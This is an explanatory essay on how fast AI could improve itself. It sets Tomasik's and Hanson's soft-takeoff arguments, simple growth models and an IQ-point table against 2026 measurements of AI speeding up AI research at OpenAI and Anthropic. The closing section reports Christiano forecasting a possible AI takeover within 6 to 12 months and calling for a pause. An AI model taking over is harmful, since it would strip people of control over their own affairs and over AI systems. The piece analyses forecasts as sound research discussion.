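Hanson had spent nine years as an AI researcher. In a passage Tomasik quotes in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Hanson says he never saw a choice of architecture, a system's overall design, make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. For most big systems, he says, getting many details right mattered far more. This is partly why he doubts a small team could get far ahead. To learn much better than its rivals, it would have to be better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. Anders Sandberg, a futures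 researcher, adds that a project needs more specialists when there is more to know, so a group that tries to get ahead in every area does not stay small.

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in his paper "No Silver Bullet" that no single development in technology or management promised even a tenfold gain in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. Tomasik takes this as a reason to doubt that a few undiscovered insights could quickly make an AI superintelligent.

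The AI researcher François Chollet wrote in 2017 that when one part of a system can improve itself, other parts become bottlenecks. For example, if AI does half of a project's work ten times faster and people do the other half at their old pace, the project takes 55% as long as before. That is a speed-up of about 1.8 times, and even an infinitely fast AI would only double the pace.

A LessWrong commenter called HungryHobo argued that software development is one of the first things people use new software for. By the time anyone has a nearly human-level AI, ordinary programmers' tools will probably already include whatever could help it program, so the AI would have less of an advantage over those programmers. HungryHobo also objected to the idea that a human-level AI would be good at programming just because it is software, since humans are made of DNA and aren't automatically experts in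 genetics. Someone replied that computers already have far more working memory than people and could check every line of a program without getting bored. Tomasik answered that human programmers can also hand such chores to simpler software.

### Tomasik's equations and the IQ example

Tomasik uses two equations to explain why many people expect a hard takeoff once AI systems can improve themselves. In both, I(t) is the intelligence of AI at time t. While people build the systems, progress depends on a constant level of human engineering ability, c:

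dI/dt = c, so I(t) = ct + constant

Once AI systems design their successors, the rate of progress depends on how intelligent they already are:

dI/dt = kI, so I(t) = Aeᵏᵗ

The first solution is a straight line and the second is an exponential curve, where A is the starting level and k sets the rate of growth.

Tomasik doubts that the second equation implies a hard takeoff, partly because the constants matter. Suppose a system starts at level 1. If people add one unit a year, while self-improvement would instead give continuous growth of 10% a year, the exponential curve takes about 36 years to catch up with the straight line. The world economy also grows roughly exponentially, but at 3% a year it takes 23 years to double.

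He also questions why the moment when machines can understand their own code would be special. People already understand the code of existing AI systems, and in 2014 they were far more intelligent than those systems. Improving something much less capable than yourself is usually easier than improving your equal, so he argues that, if anything, the intelligence explosion should already have been under way.

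He also sees no strong reason why progress should be proportional to intelligence, since the problems may get harder. Hanson's examples support this. Students learn how to learn, but the value of more schooling eventually declines. Computer tools made engineers much "smarter" without accelerating Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

HungryHobo's version of this argument measured AI progress in IQ points, while admitting that there are no good units for it. Suppose an AI starts at IQ 100 and takes a day to gain its first point. If every point is equally hard, it reaches 200 in 100 days. If each point takes 5% longer than the one before (a figure chosen here for illustration), the hundredth takes about 125 days and all hundred take about seven years. HungryHobo thought it more likely that each point would be harder than the last, because of the "utterly glacial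 pace" of AI research at the time.

So far the AI works at the same speed throughout. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats the rate of improvement as optimization power, the amount of skilled effort applied to a system, divided by recalcitrance, the effort that each further gain takes. The 5% is rising recalcitrance. A system that speeds up as it improves, or runs as many copies, also has more optimization power:

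| Assumptions | Time from IQ 100 to 200 |
|---|---|
| Every point equally hard | 100 days |
| Each point 5% harder | About 7 years |
| 5% harder, and the AI works 3% faster after each point | About 10 months |
| 5% harder, 5% faster | 100 days |
| 5% harder, 10% faster | 22 days |
| 5% harder, 100 copies that divide the work perfectly | 26 days |
| 5% harder, 100 copies, but a tenth of the work can't be divided | About 9 months |

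When the AI gains speed faster than the work gets harder, each point takes less time than the last. With a 10% gain in speed per point, the hundredth takes about 14 minutes, and the total would never exceed 22 days, however many points followed. Physical limits would stop a real system well before that. But the same 5% rise in difficulty is compatible with both a soft takeoff and a very hard one.

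### What engineers haven't seen

In the main reply to the engineers, a LessWrong commenter suggested that people who have spent years on software see recalcitrance every day, so it dominates their forecasts. Nobody has seen the optimization power of a strong AI. Another commenter noted that years in software teach people that complex things take longer than they expect, but this need not be true of an AI that improves itself.

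One reply in the thread objects that engineers are being called the biased group even though they understand one of the two variables and the other group understands neither. Knowing one variable is better than knowing none, but only if people stay uncertain about the other. An engineer who assumes that future AI will work at about the pace of a human team has replaced that uncertainty with a guess.

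Yampolskiy made a similar criticism after seeing the chart, writing to Tomasik that being too close to something can hide the big picture. He said that Uber drivers usually tell him they aren't worried about self-driving cars, and that rooms full of accountants give him blank stares when he asks about blockchain. These are anecdotes, and not worrying about a technology is different from misjudging how fast it will develop. But the comparison fits programmers better now than in 2014, because AI has begun to do a good deal of their work.

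Tomasik concedes that the speed of digital minds and the ease of copying them are perhaps the strongest arguments for a takeoff that looks fast to human observers. A human-level AI that thought 10,000 times faster than a person would do the work of 10,000 engineers if its output rose in proportion to its speed. He expected the world to have far more AI developers than that by the time such an AI existed, but with enough hardware the AI could copy itself until it outnumbered them.

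But he notes that Hanson thought faster minds would bring a one-time jump in output, not necessarily a permanently higher rate of growth. He adds that any wealthy group close to the leading edge could use the same advantages, so one project wouldn't automatically pull ahead. He also suggests that slightly less capable AI could help people respond, much as an automatic "circuit breaker" halted the stock market's 2010 flash crash faster than any trader could have.

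### What AI companies have measured

HungryHobo's prediction about tools has held up well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers working throughout the day with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with some independence. By mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour. Its researchers were already using AI below human level to build the next systems.

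The September figures also support Chollet's point about bottlenecks. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and says computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles shrink.

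In November, OpenAI (2026) published a second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the figures don't show how much the agents themselves improved. Success rates also differed greatly by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The rapid rise supports those who expected acceleration, though the engineers did predict that progress would be uneven.

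Finishing more tasks doesn't necessarily speed up research as a whole. The best evidence on whether research has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

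If that is right, AI was already speeding up AI research noticeably in 2026, while people were still in charge of it. But the estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A doubling is well short of Brooks's factor of ten, though he was writing about software projects and METR measured the progress of AI models.

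The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread. The comment, posted after METR's assessment came out, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speedup, because agents were not good enough then, so the second may simply have come from Anthropic adopting the same training method later.

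Each company's scores rose in a roughly straight line before its jump and in a steeper straight line after it. In Tomasik's terms, that looks like the first equation with a larger c. Under the second equation, the slope would keep rising. The units are a problem here too, because equal steps on a benchmark index need not be equal steps in intelligence. METR's account is also compatible with nostalgebraist's, since METR acknowledges that factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025. A longer run of data from Anthropic should help distinguish between the two explanations.

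### A sevenfold change in one measure

The most dramatic figure comes from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models, tested on text from the company's own codebase. The paper's logarithmic measure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February, roughly seven times faster.

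In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw objects that ordinary causes could explain much of the change. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, at the bend in the curve, it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and then used computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone rules it out.

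Loss also covers only part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Two broader capability indices, one of them the ECI, show no matching break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis for this mismatch, which is that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs. Whether or not the hypothesis is right, a sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean that AI became more capable seven times faster.

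### Two attempts to model what comes next

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI went from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. The group checked the scenario's early predictions in Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure it later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

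The group also has a mathematical model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define full coding automation as the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They prefer to estimate when this will happen by extrapolating from how much AI already speeds up the engineers' work. In August, their forecasts had barely changed.

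METR's assessment of Anthropic changed that. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to imply that AI assistance had made progress 1.7 times faster. They then estimated when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team without AI:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
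|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent gains in AI's research judgement continue in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date needs the most caution. Before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of the model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. Keeping only the runs that match that speed-up therefore relies on combinations of assumptions that the forecasters had thought very unlikely. They also say they haven't worked out why the model was wrong. The simpler methods agree better with one another, but most extend short trends at a single company.

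In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought breaks the feedback into three stages: the extra research labour a more capable AI provides, the amount that labour adds to total research effort when computing power is limited, and the further progress that effort produces. An intelligence explosion requires the whole loop to be strong enough to keep accelerating without more computing power. The first two stages correspond roughly to optimization power and the third to recalcitrance.

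Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed and the third a bit stronger. His view of the second has changed only slightly. The doubling at Anthropic counts against the most extreme version of the bottleneck argument, in which extra labour barely helps unless growth in computing power also speeds up. Davidson finds a more moderate version more plausible, in which computing power caps progress at several times today's pace. The doubling doesn't test that version, and he says an explosion is "far from inevitable".

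He also separates the question of how soon AI will fully automate AI research from the question of whether progress will keep accelerating afterwards. The recent evidence makes the two easy to confuse. All the measurements above come from the approach to full automation, while Tomasik's chart is about the later stage, for which estimates still depend on models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The original disagreement between the engineers and their critics was about whether it would compound.

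### Later views of people on the chart

Tomasik still expected a soft takeoff when he last updated his longer essay, in January 2019. OpenAI, which Altman came to lead, aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but a target date is not a forecast of takeoff speed.

Christiano's forecasts have changed more clearly. In 2014 he thought it very unlikely that rapid, discontinuous and unanticipated developments would bring AI to superhuman levels. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by November 2026 Christiano was predicting very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and calling for a pause.

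Christiano may not have adopted Yudkowsky's picture. An acceleration that outside evaluators can measure in advance is hardly "unanticipated", and it could be very fast without a sudden jump. But in 2018 he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the current rate, and a takeover within a year would leave no time for it. By that standard he has moved some way towards the fast side. He has also gained practical experience since 2014, including several years at OpenAI, so his shift is opposite to the trend on Tomasik's chart.
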